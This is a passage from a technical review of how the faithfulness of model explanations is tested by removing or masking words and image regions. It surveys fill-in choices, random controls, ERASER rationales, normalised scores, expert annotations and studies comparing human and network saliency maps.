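Models also respond differently when the same words are removed. BERT's average sufficiency drop was positive across the tasks, while ModernBERT's was mostly negative, meaning that it was more confident with the marked words alone than with the full text. Kamp and colleagues suggest that the models may differ in how they handle missing context, such as connecting words. If so, the result doesn't show that ModernBERT depends more on human evidence than BERT does.

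Developers can also train text models on altered inputs, masking random words in some of the training texts so that the model is used to gaps before a removal test. If they do this when they first train the model, they don't need a second network, and the test applies to the model that people actually use. But such training may change which evidence the model uses, because when any word might be missing, the training favors relying on several words.

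### What each fill-in distorts

| Fill-in | Advantage | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | Leaves no foreign symbol | Breaks the grammar and joins words that were apart |
| Dropping image tokens | Adds no pixels | Removes whole squares only, and the positions of the rest still show where the gap is |
| Grey or black | Removes all detail | Adds hard edges, biases convolutional networks and reveals the shape of the mask |
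| Blur | Adds no hard edges inside the object | Keeps colours and rough shapes, so some evidence remains |
| Average of neighbours plus noise | Disguises scattered pixels | Turns a large region into a smooth patch |
| Mask token | Keeps the other words in position | May be unfamiliar after training on complete texts, and shows how many words are missing |
| Generated content | Can look like an ordinary photograph | Adds new evidence, or restores what the experimenter removed |

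In *GeoBiaset* (2026), the loss of accuracy depended on how part of the photograph was hidden. The model had to name the continent where each photograph was taken, and its accuracy on complete photographs was 81.9%. When one region was hidden, accuracy fell to 73.4% with black, 73.6% with grey and 76.7% with blur. That is a drop of 8.5 points with black but only 5.2 with blur. Blur may have left some evidence visible or disturbed the model less, and these figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

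The experiment avoids this problem by comparing two versions of each photograph, the original and one in which an image editor had inserted a person. The researchers put the same mask over the person in the edited version and over the same area in the original. Since the same area was hidden in both versions, any remaining difference had to come from the visible background. With black masks, that difference was only 0.7 points, so the editor had hardly damaged the rest of the scene.

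*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a procedure for filling a hole in a photograph with generated content without relying on a single guess. A language model is given the masked photograph and proposes up to five kinds of content that could plausibly be there. An image generator then fills the hole five times, based on these proposals, and all five pictures count equally. The surroundings can still reveal the category. For example, if the hole is in the middle of a harbour, several of the proposals may be boats.

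No fill-in is neutral, so it makes sense to use several. *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026) replaces medical images with blank, grey, noisy, blurred or shuffled ones, or with a different image altogether. It averages the model's loss of accuracy over all of these to check that the effect is not specific to blank images.

### Building a fair random baseline

A poor fill-in distorts the result less if the experimenter also uses it in the control. Unfamiliarity then contributes to both drops, and subtracting one from the other removes much of its effect. This works only if the control input is as unfamiliar to the network as the input it is compared with.

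Scattered pixels are a poor control for a solid region. Song and colleagues removed equal areas from photographs of 200 bird species, either as random single pixels or as one random rectangle, and retrained the network each time:

| Share removed | Accuracy with scattered pixels removed | Accuracy with one rectangle removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
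| 70% | 67.72% | 17.05% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

Removing a rectangle does far more damage than removing pixels at random, although neither choice uses any knowledge of birds or of the network. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can still recognise a wing when half of its pixels are missing at random, but not when the whole wing is gone.

Suppose people mark a solid region that covers half of each photograph, and a network retrained without it reaches 45% accuracy. Removing a random rectangle of the same size instead gives about 28%, so the marked region is less important to the network than an average region of that size. A comparison with scattered removal alone would have wrongly suggested that the marked region is especially important, because scattered removal gives about 71%, which is 26 points higher than removing the marked region.

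Without retraining, the error can also go in the opposite direction, because a random-removal control could do more damage than removing the evidence and hide a real effect. Random removal leaves grey specks all over a photograph, and these disturb a network's filters everywhere, which is how it reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.5%.

A fair control should match the chosen part in several respects:

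- **Area.** It covers the same number of pixels, or the same number of words.
- **Contiguity.** A solid region needs a solid control, ideally the same outline moved elsewhere without overlapping the original. A phrase of four words needs another run of four words.
- **Position.** Objects tend to be near the centre of a photograph, so a control that always lands in a corner mostly covers sky or floor.
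- **Word type.** An adjective needs another adjective as its control, because deleting "the" rarely changes much.

With many random controls per input, the experimenter can calculate how unusual the chosen part is:

p = (1 + number of controls with a drop at least as large) / (1 + number of controls)

For example, suppose removing a marked region lowers a score by 0.30. Removing each of 99 control regions with the same outline lowers it by 0.08 on average, and three of them lower it by at least 0.30. Then p = (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04, so few regions of this shape matter as much. The part of the drop specific to the marked region is 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22.

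This result applies to only one image. For a whole dataset, the experimenter subtracts the average control drop from the main drop in each image and tests whether the average difference is above zero. The 99 controls make the estimate for each image more precise, but each image still counts as one observation. Experimenters often express the uncertainty as a bootstrap interval, which they calculate by repeatedly drawing new sets of images from the original set and recalculating the average.

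### Equal-area controls in practice

In *Look at Where You Think*, Wang, Wu and Wang (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B, a vision-language model that writes out its reasoning, on questions about small details in large photographs, such as the colour of a kite. Masking the region with the answer reduced accuracy by 22.1 percentage points more than masking an equal area elsewhere, and the effect was larger for smaller regions. The mask's unfamiliarity should do similar harm in either place, so most of this difference probably reflects lost evidence.

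They also tested, without painting over any pixels, whether the relevant region was enough on its own. The model's image encoder processed the complete photograph, and the researchers then kept only the tokens from that region. Accuracy on two benchmarks was 60.7% with those tokens, 60.1% with all the tokens, and 38.0% with an equal area of other tokens. The region's tokens were enough to match the accuracy of the full set, although the encoder may already have mixed some information from the surroundings into them.

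Hiding a random area of the same size is a weak control because that area is often plain background. A larger drop from hiding the chosen region may then mean only that objects matter more than background. *When Evidence Vanishes* includes a stricter test for questions about which of several highlighted regions shows a lesion. The control hides a highlighted region that is not the answer.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues combined both kinds of control in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (November 2026). They trained small classifiers on the internal representations of DINOv3, a large image network whose weights they left unchanged. For each of four categories, they trained two classifiers to recognise the same thing from different parts of the picture. For example, one chainsaw classifier was meant to rely on the saw and the other on the wood.

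To check whether this had worked, they masked parts of the input:

1. Mask the part that the classifier should rely on, and record how far its score for the category falls, as a percentage of the original score.
2. Mask a control of equal area elsewhere in the image.
3. Mask the part that the other classifier should rely on.
4. Mask a control of equal area for that part too.

| Category | Part the classifier should rely on | Fall when this part is masked | Effect of masking the other part |
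|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | Saw | 63% | Score rises |
| Chainsaw | Wood | 75% | Almost none |
| Church | Church | 31% | Almost none |
| Church | Trees | 71% | Almost none |
| Parachute | Canopy | 29% | At most a 5% fall |
| Parachute | Person | 60% | At most a 5% fall |

The equal-area controls show how much of each drop in score would occur with any mask of the same size. For example, if a control lowered the saw classifier's score by 5%, 58 points of the 63% drop would be specific to the saw.

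Comparing the two classifiers gives even stronger evidence. Masking the saw affects only the first chainsaw classifier, and masking the wood lowers only the second's score. A general sensitivity to masks can't produce this pattern. Both classifiers receive the same representation from the same network, so a mask over the saw is equally unfamiliar to both, and if it merely disturbed the network, both scores should fall.

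A parachute classifier without this special training lost only about 7% when either part was masked. It may be able to use either part, like the OR model, or it may rely on something else, such as the sky. Masking both parts at once would help distinguish these possibilities.

Fel and colleagues also trained a golf ball classifier to rely on the tee when there is one and on the ball otherwise. In pictures with a tee, masking the tee lowered the score by about 27% and masking the ball lowered it by about 7%. In pictures without a tee, the classifier depended on the ball. An experimenter who averaged over all the pictures would wrongly conclude that the classifier always uses a bit of both.

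The percentages are hard to compare between classifiers because the score is a logit, the raw number a network computes before converting its outputs into probabilities. Adding 10 to the logit of every category would leave all the probabilities unchanged but make each percentage smaller. A fall of 75% therefore doesn't mean the classifier lost three quarters of its accuracy, or even that its answer changed. The researchers also chose the parts for these tests themselves, rather than using parts that people had marked as their own evidence.

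## 2020–2026: Testing the words that human annotators mark

The seven datasets in ERASER, the benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues built from human rationales, cover different tasks and very different lengths of text:

| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Decide whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome in a clinical trial | 4,761 |
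| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a Wikipedia article | 3,583 |
| Movie Reviews | Decide whether a review is favourable | 774 |
| FEVER | Decide whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 |
| MultiRC | Decide whether an answer to a question about a passage is true | 303 |
| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice question that needs common sense | 28 |
| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 |

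A model map scores every word, so the experimenter has to decide how many to remove. One option in ERASER is to remove as many words as people marked on average in that dataset. The other is to remove the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and average the necessity drops, which is similar to the area over the curve that Samek and colleagues calculated for images.

The average also includes a drop of zero for the complete text. If the other five drops are 0.01, 0.06, 0.13, 0.25 and 0.45, their sum is 0.90 and the average of all six is 0.15. Because of the extra zero, even a model whose score fell from 1 to 0 at the first removal would average only 0.83. ERASER averages the sufficiency drop over the same five levels.

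These scores can disagree with human marks. On the clinical trials, attention weights agreed with the marks much better than random scores did (0.506 against 0.014), but removing the words with the highest weights barely changed the model's confidence, which rose by 0.002 on average. The result for BoolQ was similar. The models for these two datasets were the least accurate in the comparison, and no method found words whose removal had much effect on them.

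This comparison used people's marks only as a standard for judging model maps. Carton and colleagues then asked what happens when the experimenter removes the human rationales themselves.

### Good models, poor scores

Carton and colleagues used four ERASER datasets (Movie Reviews, FEVER, MultiRC and e-SNLI), along with WikiAttack and SST. WikiAttack consists of Wikipedia comments in which people marked personal attacks, and SST is the collection of film-review snippets with a rating for every phrase. The average share of the text covered by the rationales ranged from 11% in full film reviews to 35% in the snippets.

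They trained four kinds of model on each dataset: logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word; a random forest, which combines many decision trees; an LSTM; and RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. RoBERTa was the most accurate on all six datasets. Yet in five of the six, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or the random forest.

A model can get a good sufficiency score just because its confidence is low. If its confidence is 0.55 on the full text and 0.50 on an empty one, its sufficiency drop will usually be small whichever words remain. The worse models' better scores therefore don't necessarily mean that they rely more on human evidence.

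The necessity drop is instead larger for confident models. For RoBERTa, it averaged between 0.3 and 0.5 across the datasets, while for logistic regression and the random forest it was generally far lower. It also depended little on how thorough the annotators had tried to be. The annotators of the film reviews were not asked to mark all the evidence, but RoBERTa's drop on these reviews was the second largest of the six datasets.

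### The null difference

To make models comparable, Carton and colleagues measure how much confidence a model has to lose. They call this the null difference:

null difference = m(x) − m(empty input)

They then express both drops as shares of it:

normalised comprehensiveness = necessity drop / null difference

normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency drop / null difference

They set negative drops to zero and limit both results to the range from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The table applies this to the invented film review from the beginning of the report, and to a second invented model that is more hesitant:

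| | Original model | Hesitant model |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Without the marked words | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Marked words alone | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Empty input | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Null difference | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Necessity drop | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Sufficiency drop | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.90 | 0.67 |

When the marked words are removed, each model loses about three quarters of the confidence it had gained from the review, even though the original model's necessity drop is much larger. Both models have a sufficiency drop of 0.04, but that is a third of the confidence the hesitant model had gained.

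Normalised scores for the marked words should still be compared with a random-removal baseline rather than with zero. For the original model, randomly choosing as many words as the annotators marked gives a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.17 and a normalised sufficiency of 0.19.

On real data, normalisation removed some of the differences between labels. In FEVER, deleting the marked evidence had more effect when RoBERTa's answer was "refutes" than when it was "supports". After normalisation the two effects were about equal, which suggests that the model tended to answer "supports" by default, so its confidence in that answer had less room to fall. In Movie Reviews and MultiRC, a similar difference remained after normalisation, so a default answer can't explain it.

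The method becomes unreliable when the null difference is close to zero, because each score is then one tiny number divided by another. This happens when a model would give the same answer to an empty input as to the full text.

### Annotator, model or metric

A human rationale can score poorly because of the marks, the model or the test, and Carton and colleagues give examples of each. Two of their examples, the Wikipedia comment with an unmarked second attack and the album with an unmarked title, are annotator errors, because people left out evidence that the task required or that was enough by itself.

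In an example from e-SNLI, the first sentence describes a man who sits on a couch, and the second says that he is "laying down". Annotators marked "sits" and "laying", which are all a person needs to see the contradiction. Removing the two words lowered RoBERTa's confidence by 0.999, but keeping only those words lowered it by 0.998. Carton and colleagues suggest that the model had not learned that sitting and lying exclude each other. The second drop may also have come from giving the model two isolated words as input, so the example doesn't clearly show whether the model or the test is at fault.

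The clearest metric error comes from a harmless WikiAttack comment, "makes sense. have a good one." Annotators had no attack to mark, so the rationale was empty. RoBERTa predicts "no attack" even when it receives no text, so this empty rationale scored 0.971 for sufficiency and 0 for comprehensiveness. Neither score measures the model's use of evidence. Across all harmless comments, normalisation lowered the sufficiency score to just above that of an empty input.

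### Training on the marked words alone

A model's confidence can drop without changing its answer, so Carton and colleagues also measured accuracy. They compared RoBERTa in three conditions: trained and tested on full texts, trained on full texts but tested on rationales, and trained and tested on rationales. The model in the last condition was trained on fragments, so a low score is more likely to mean that the rationales are missing information.

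In four of the six datasets, accuracy was higher on rationales than on full texts in at least one of the two conditions. The sufficiency score predicted these differences poorly. MultiRC and SST had almost the same score, about 0.85, but when the model trained on full texts received only the rationales, its accuracy rose on MultiRC and fell on SST. Training on rationales helped most on e-SNLI, where the model trained on full texts had done badly with rationales alone.

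One possible reason for the gain on e-SNLI is that the annotators knew the label and revealed it by where they put their marks, regardless of what the marked words meant. According to DeYoung and colleagues, annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence for a contradiction but could mark words only in the second sentence if the answer was "neither". A model trained on these rationales could therefore learn that an empty first sentence means "neither". The outline of a masked region can reveal the category of an image in the same way.

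### Fidelity curves

Neither drop shows whether a rationale contains unnecessary words. A person who marks the entire text, for example, gets perfect scores on both. Carton and colleagues therefore remove a random 5% of the words from the rationale, then 10%, and so on up to 100%, and recalculate both normalised scores each time. They average the scores over several random draws at each step and call the results fidelity curves.

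The OR and AND models show how to read them. Suppose people marked both of the words that matter, and the experimenter takes one of them out of the rationale:

| Model | Sufficiency of the remaining word | Comprehensiveness of the remaining word |
|---|---|---|
| OR | Stays at 1 | Falls to 0 |
| AND | Falls to 0 | Stays at 1 |

Comprehensiveness falls for the OR model because the word taken out of the rationale joins the remaining text. So when sufficiency falls slowly and comprehensiveness falls fast, this indicates that the words are redundant. The opposite pattern indicates that they depend on each other.

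In Movie Reviews, WikiAttack and SST, the curves suggested redundancy; a reviewer who dislikes a film, for example, usually says so more than once. In MultiRC and e-SNLI, they suggested dependence, plausibly because MultiRC questions require several sentences and e-SNLI requires comparing two. In FEVER, both curves fell fast. In one passage, Carton and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant words, but their key to the curves lists it as a sign of a concise rationale.

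The curves are weak at detecting irrelevant words. A ten-word rationale in which only one word matters has the same average curve as one in which each word contributes a tenth of the evidence. When 30% of the words are removed at random, the first rationale keeps its full score in 70% of draws and loses all of it in the rest, for an average of 0.7, while the second scores 0.7 every time. Only the spread between draws distinguishes the two.

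### Raising the scores without changing the model's answers

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that a developer can obtain almost any score on these measures. Their method exploits how easy it is to tell a fragment from a complete text:

1. Choose a model and a way of selecting the most important 10% of words.
2. Train a second network, the detector, to recognise whether an input is a complete text, a set of selected words or a text without its selected words. For fragments, it also learns to recognise which label the model had given to the complete text.
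3. If the input is complete, pass it to the original model.
4. If it contains only the selected words, report a confidence of 1 in the original label.
5. If the selected words are missing, report a confidence of 0.

On complete film reviews, the accuracy and, in nearly all cases, the selected words stayed the same. The comprehensiveness scores did not:

| How the words were selected | Original model | With the detector |
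|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the detector, randomly chosen words scored higher than the best selection did with the original model. On BoolQ, the score for integrated gradients rose from 0.03 to 0.73. Sufficiency improved less because it was already high. The original model averaged 85.8% confidence when given only the selected words from film reviews.

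Normalising the scores does not protect against this. With a perfect detector, the necessity drop equals the model's entire confidence and the sufficiency drop is zero or less, so both normalised scores reach 1 whichever words are selected.

Few developers would build such a detector, but the result matters for honest tests too, because two models can give the same answers for the same reasons on every text they process in use and still differ in how they react to fragments. A milder effect occurs during ordinary training. Carton and colleagues found that RoBERTa's accuracy levelled off after one pass through the training data, while its scores for the same human rationales kept rising and falling.

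Hsia and colleagues also tested EVAL-X, a method that gives the selected words to a separate evaluator trained on randomly masked texts. It is meant to catch systems whose selections merely encode the label, such as by selecting a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. Two simple ways of encoding the label still achieved the best possible scores.

### Lawyers and broken sentences

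Researchers have nevertheless continued to use the normalised scores. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) also built a removal test into the selection of words. For each text, its method tries several model maps, rationale lengths and forms (scattered words or one continuous passage) and keeps the combination whose removal changes the model's output most. The resulting rationales were significantly more comprehensive than those of any single map on all four datasets, as expected, because the method selects for almost the same quantity that comprehensiveness measures.

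In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), Namazov, Koref and Habernal tested this method, ISR, on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They also tested MaRC, which searches for a short set of passages that is both sufficient and comprehensive. The model predicted whether the court had found a violation, with an F1 score of 0.77.

| Source of the passages | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness |
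|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 |

A legal expert then read the selected passages from ten cases and judged whether they supported a finding of violation and whether they were enough to reach one. Seven of the ten sets selected by MaRC met neither condition, as did nine of the ten selected by ISR. Many of the passages were fragments such as "stated that, based" or parts of dates.

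Another expert had marked passages in the same ten cases by hand, choosing whole paragraphs or long continuous parts that told the story in order. These passages came to 3,959 tokens, compared with 5,183 for MaRC, but the judging expert found them far more sufficient.

The expert's verdict concerns plausibility, so it doesn't establish that the model decides cases on the basis of fragments. A fragment that means nothing to a lawyer may still drive the output, but the high scores are weak evidence that it does, because MaRC searches for passages with high scores. In a test with retraining, like that of Hooker and colleagues, ISR did better than MaRC, and neither was the best method overall. Running the removal test on the passages the lawyer marked would test more directly whether the model uses the same evidence as the lawyer.

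### Cancer reports without the diagnosis

Expert marks played a larger part in Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*. Their data included 99,125 highlights from pathology reports, in which specialists had marked the words that show where a cancer started. An average highlight had 14 words and covered about 4% of its report. The researchers trained models to choose among 69 sites in the body and tested all of them on complete reports:

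| Training text | Accuracy of the basic model | Accuracy of an extended model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete reports | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| Reports without the highlights | 88.1% | 90.0% |
| Highlights alone | 80.1% | 78.0% |

Removing the words that specialists had marked made almost no difference to accuracy. Pathology reports repeat information, so a model can learn the cancer site from other sentences. Scores that gave rare cancers equal weight fell a little more, from 0.567 to 0.553 for the basic model, which suggests that the marked words matter more when there are few examples to learn from.

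The low accuracy in the bottom row is harder to interpret. A model trained on 14-word highlights had to classify reports of several hundred words, so the unfamiliar input may explain part of the lost accuracy. Carton and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their rationale-trained models on rationales. The reports may also be unusual, since specialists highlighted words only when they disagreed with the first suggestion of an automatic coding system.

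### When annotators mark different words

People often disagree about which words are evidence of hate speech. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) used one English and one Portuguese dataset with several annotators per post. Agreement on which words to mark was 0.49 in English and 0.62 in Portuguese, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

In one English post, two annotators chose the label "hate speech" and marked words about immigration, religion and politics. The third chose "offensive" and also marked "idiot". A map based on majority vote leaves out "idiot", so a removal test with that map cannot show whether a model relies on the word. A map of every word that any annotator marked would include it.

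Muscato and colleagues trained models to direct their attention towards different versions of the human map, then ran removal tests on the words with the most attention. For one kind of model on the Portuguese data, comprehensiveness fell from 0.454 with training on majority marks to 0.259 with training on all marks combined. On the English data, the same change made almost no difference (0.417 and 0.428).

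They report a strong negative correlation between comprehensiveness and sufficiency and describe it as a trade-off. But they measure sufficiency as a drop, so lower values are better, and the negative correlation means that models that did better on one measure tended to do better on the other. In the Portuguese results, the model with the highest comprehensiveness also had the smallest sufficiency drop.

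### Do sufficient rationales make better teachers?

If a rationale is sufficient for a model, training the model to concentrate on the marked words might help it. Kamp and colleagues tested this by adding a training goal that rewards a model for putting its attention on those words. This improved the average result on six to eight of the 14 versions of their six datasets, depending on the model. The largest benefit they highlight was for BERT when recognising arguments in sentences about unfamiliar topics. Its F1 score rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

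The sufficiency drop did not predict where the training would help. For individual texts, BERT and GPT-Neo were more often right on those with the largest drops, the reverse of what Kamp and colleagues had expected. They conclude that the measure reflects how the unmarked context affects the answer rather than how informative the marked words are, and propose calling it "contextual impact".

Part of this pattern may be built into the calculation, because they measured the drop in the probability of the correct label rather than of the model's own answer. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.1, the drop cannot exceed 0.1. Large drops are possible only on texts where the model favours the correct label.

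They also found smaller drops on English hate speech when they combined all annotators' marks than when they kept only the words that every annotator had marked. But a combined rationale is longer, so the drop would be smaller even if the extra words were random. Comparing each version with the same number of random words would show whether the disputed words add anything.

Metzner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about training. Adding 96,679 highlights to the training data raised the basic model's accuracy from 88.5% to 88.8%, and keeping only the more sufficient ones gave 88.8% to 89.0%. Adding the same number of complete reports gave 90.3%. When accuracy is the main goal, they recommend paying specialists to label more reports rather than to highlight words.

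### Three criteria, three winners

Even a perfectly executed test leaves open which score to trust. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that common criteria can rank the same two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Besides the two drops, they considered infidelity, which checks whether the importance scores predict the effect of a change to the input:

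infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

Their proof is an example with four features, here called words A to D. The model's score is 1.00 with all four present. Removing A alone lowers it by 0.60, B by 0.15, C by 0.10 and D by 0.05. The score for some pairs of words is:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.05 |
| B and C | 0.35 |
| C and D | 0.30 |
| A and D | 0.25 |

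Three explanations assign different importance to the words. The two drops use only the two words that each explanation ranks highest:

| Importance of A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency drop (low is good) | Necessity drop (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | A, B | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | B, C | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | C, D | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

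Each explanation is best on one criterion. The first predicts the effect of every single removal exactly, but its top two words are nearly useless by themselves. The third has the largest necessity drop, because removing C and D leaves only A and B and lowers the score to 0.05. Adding a word never lowers the model's score, so the model isn't behaving erratically.

The same reversal can occur with human maps. If one group of people marks B and C and another marks C and D, the first group's evidence scores better on the sufficiency drop and the second group's scores better on the necessity drop.

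Shanklin and colleagues argue that a better measurement procedure would not remove such conflicts. A set of highlighted words can mean "the answer depends on these" or "these are enough for the answer", and each criterion tests a different claim. Necessity and sufficiency are different properties, as the OR and AND models show, but researchers often report both as measures of faithfulness. The proof shows that the choice between them can determine which explanation scores higher.

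They therefore want evaluators to justify their criterion by how it will be used. In the United States, for example, a lender that refuses credit must state the principal reasons. These notices are meant to discourage discrimination and help applicants see where they fell short. An applicant deciding what to improve needs to know which changes would affect the score, and a list of facts that would have been enough for a refusal may not show this.

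## 2021–2026: Masking images for people and models with each other's maps

Most tests of marked words run in one direction: people supply the evidence, and the experimenter removes it from a model's input. With photographs, researchers can also do the reverse and ask people what they recognise when only the regions on a model's map are visible. A two-way experiment combines both:

1. Mask an image with a model map, so that only the highest-ranked regions remain, and test people on it.
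2. Mask it with a human map in the same way, and test the model.
3. Repeat both tests with masks made for different images.

The control is a mask borrowed from another image. It reveals about as much area, in patches of similar size and smoothness, but their positions are unrelated to the image underneath. If people and models both do better with the right mask than with a borrowed one, each one's map marks regions that the other can use. Both experiments test whether the chosen regions are sufficient, because the mask hides everything else.

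### ClickMe

In an earlier experiment, people both made the maps and were tested with them. In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley and colleagues collected the maps with a game called ClickMe. A player saw a photograph with its category name and moved the mouse over the most informative parts. A network received only those parts as input. The sooner it recognised the object, the more points the player won. Each round lasted at most seven seconds.

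The maps correlated strongly with those from an older version of the game, in which the partner was another person. This is evidence against the possibility that players learned what helps this network rather than what helps people.

In the follow-up test with partly revealed pictures of animals, 120 new participants reached their best accuracy when they could see only the 6% of pixels that ClickMe players had marked most often. When maps of what attracts attention determined which parts were revealed, participants did not reach their best accuracy until the whole picture was visible. The experiment did not test whether the 6% marked by ClickMe players would also be enough for a network.

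### Six human maps of the same photographs

*Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* (Langlois, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested both people and models on images masked with each other's maps. It used 25 photographs, each with six human maps, three from new experiments and three from existing eye-movement recordings.

| Human map | What people did | Correlation with the shared map |
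|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Rated how recognisable or informative each small patch was | 0.75 |
| Change sensitivity | Judged whether a dot on the image had moved slightly | 0.74 |
| Spatial memory | Placed a dot from memory; the next person then had to remember that position | 0.42 |
| Eye movements (three maps) | Looked freely, searched for an object, or searched for what stood out | 0.73 to 0.81 |

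The three new tasks required 75 experiments, one for each task with each photograph. Three masking experiments and one to collect captions brought the total to 79, with 7,810 participants. According to the appendix, the participant count is the number of completed tasks, so it includes some people more than once.

The six human maps differed considerably, with correlations between pairs ranging from 0.14 to 0.86. Langlois and colleagues therefore also calculated a shared map, the weighted combination that captures most of what the six have in common. It accounted for 53.3% of their variation.

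The researchers compared these maps with model maps from 14 networks. Ten were ordinary networks, whose maps they computed with six methods, and four had built-in attention. Some methods produce speckled maps and others smooth ones, so the researchers blurred each kind of map by whatever amount gave the best match with people. The highest average correlation with the shared map was 0.71. It was still 0.71 when they chose the blur on 12 photographs and tested it on the other 13, so fitting the blur to the human data did not inflate the figure much.

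### Whose attention is it?

AlexNet, a simple network from 2012, gave the best match when paired with guided backpropagation averaged over noisy copies of the image. The match was much poorer when AlexNet was paired with Grad-CAM, which combines the activity maps of a network's last convolutional layer.

Across all the model maps, the method used to make each map accounted for 35.9% of the variation in agreement with people, the network's architecture for 25.3% and its training data for 1.5%. Methods based on guided backpropagation had an average correlation of 0.51 with the shared map, compared with 0.38 for built-in attention and 0.27 for Grad-CAM and related methods.

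A researcher would conclude that AlexNet's attention is human-like with one method of drawing the map and that it isn't with another. AlexNet performs the same computation whichever method the researcher uses, so a difference between the two maps can't be a difference in the evidence the network used. This weakens any claim that a model "attends" to the same regions as people.

A high correlation doesn't show which method is right, either. In the retraining test by Hooker and colleagues, guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking. Langlois and colleagues found that two older programs, which predict where people look without recognising anything, matched the human maps about as well as the best network maps did. Some of the agreement may arise because edges and contrast attract people's attention and also show up in the maps.

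### Masks from a network, tested on people

In the first masking experiment, Langlois and colleagues made masks from three kinds of AlexNet map. Participants saw a grey version of each photograph for 200 milliseconds, with half its area visible, and chose the best description from a list. Each person saw five photographs with their own masks and five with masks from other photographs. The researchers rotated the masks from other photographs at random and discarded any whose correlation with the photograph's own mask was 0.4 or more.

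They measured performance as:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often people choose a description when it is correct, and the false-alarm rate is how often they choose it when it is wrong. Z converts each rate into standard deviations. With 80% hits and 10% false alarms, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. Someone who chose "lighthouse" for every picture would have equal rates and a d′ of 0.

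People did significantly better with the right masks for all three kinds of map. They also did significantly better with the right masks from guided backpropagation than with those from Grad-CAM or a related method, Score-CAM (p < 0.001 for both). So the maps that best matched human maps also revealed the regions most useful to people.

But all three kinds of map came from the same network, AlexNet, and people's scores still changed with the method. So this experiment tests how useful a map is to people rather than what the network relies on.

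### Masks from people, tested on networks

The second experiment comes closer to testing reliance. The researchers masked each photograph with its own human map and with the maps of the other 24, this time in colour so that the images would be less unfamiliar to the networks. They scored each network by:

inverse rank = N / (r + N)

N is the number of categories the network can choose from, and r is the rank it gives on the masked image to the category it chose for the complete image. The scores were significantly higher with the right masks for all six human maps and for the shared map.

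The score is lenient, however. A network with 1,000 categories scores 0.999 if it still ranks its original answer first, 0.909 if that answer drops to 100th place, and 0.5 if it drops to last. An average can therefore be high even if the networks rarely keep their original answers.

The published statistics allow a rough calculation of effect sizes. Partial eta squared is the share of variation that a factor explains once the other factors' effects are set aside, so the shares need not add up to 1:

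| Factor | Published F value | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|
| Right or borrowed mask | F(1, 176) = 184.85 | 0.51 |
| Kind of human map | F(6, 176) = 49.65 | 0.63 |
| Interaction between the two | F(6, 176) = 6.54 | 0.18 |

The kind of map mattered at least as much as whether the mask was made from the image it covered. Some kinds gave higher scores even when the masks came from other images, and the appendix suggests that those maps' general properties may have suited the networks.

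Langlois and colleagues name the small number of photographs as their main limitation. In the appendix, which reports each photograph separately, the effect of the right mask is significant for only five of the 25: a lighthouse, a boat, a house, a dog and a beach. The experiment also doesn't test whether networks need the regions people select. It shows that networks can use those regions, but they might do just as well with the rest of the image.

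### The same fragments for both

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues gave people and a network the same image fragments. Earlier studies, which they review, had puzzling results. In one, people recognised scenes from fewer pieces when the pieces were chosen using a network's map than when other people chose them. In others, networks did better with regions chosen by people. These studies used different images and different kinds of map, so Müller and colleagues varied both within one study.

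They used 60 photographs: 20 of objects (lighthouses and windmills), 20 of indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and 20 of landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). Everything was black except the 5% of each picture that ranked highest on one of four maps:

- where people looked while classifying the picture
- the outlines people drew around the most relevant part
- Grad-CAM
- XRAI, which divides the picture into segments and ranks them by their integrated gradients

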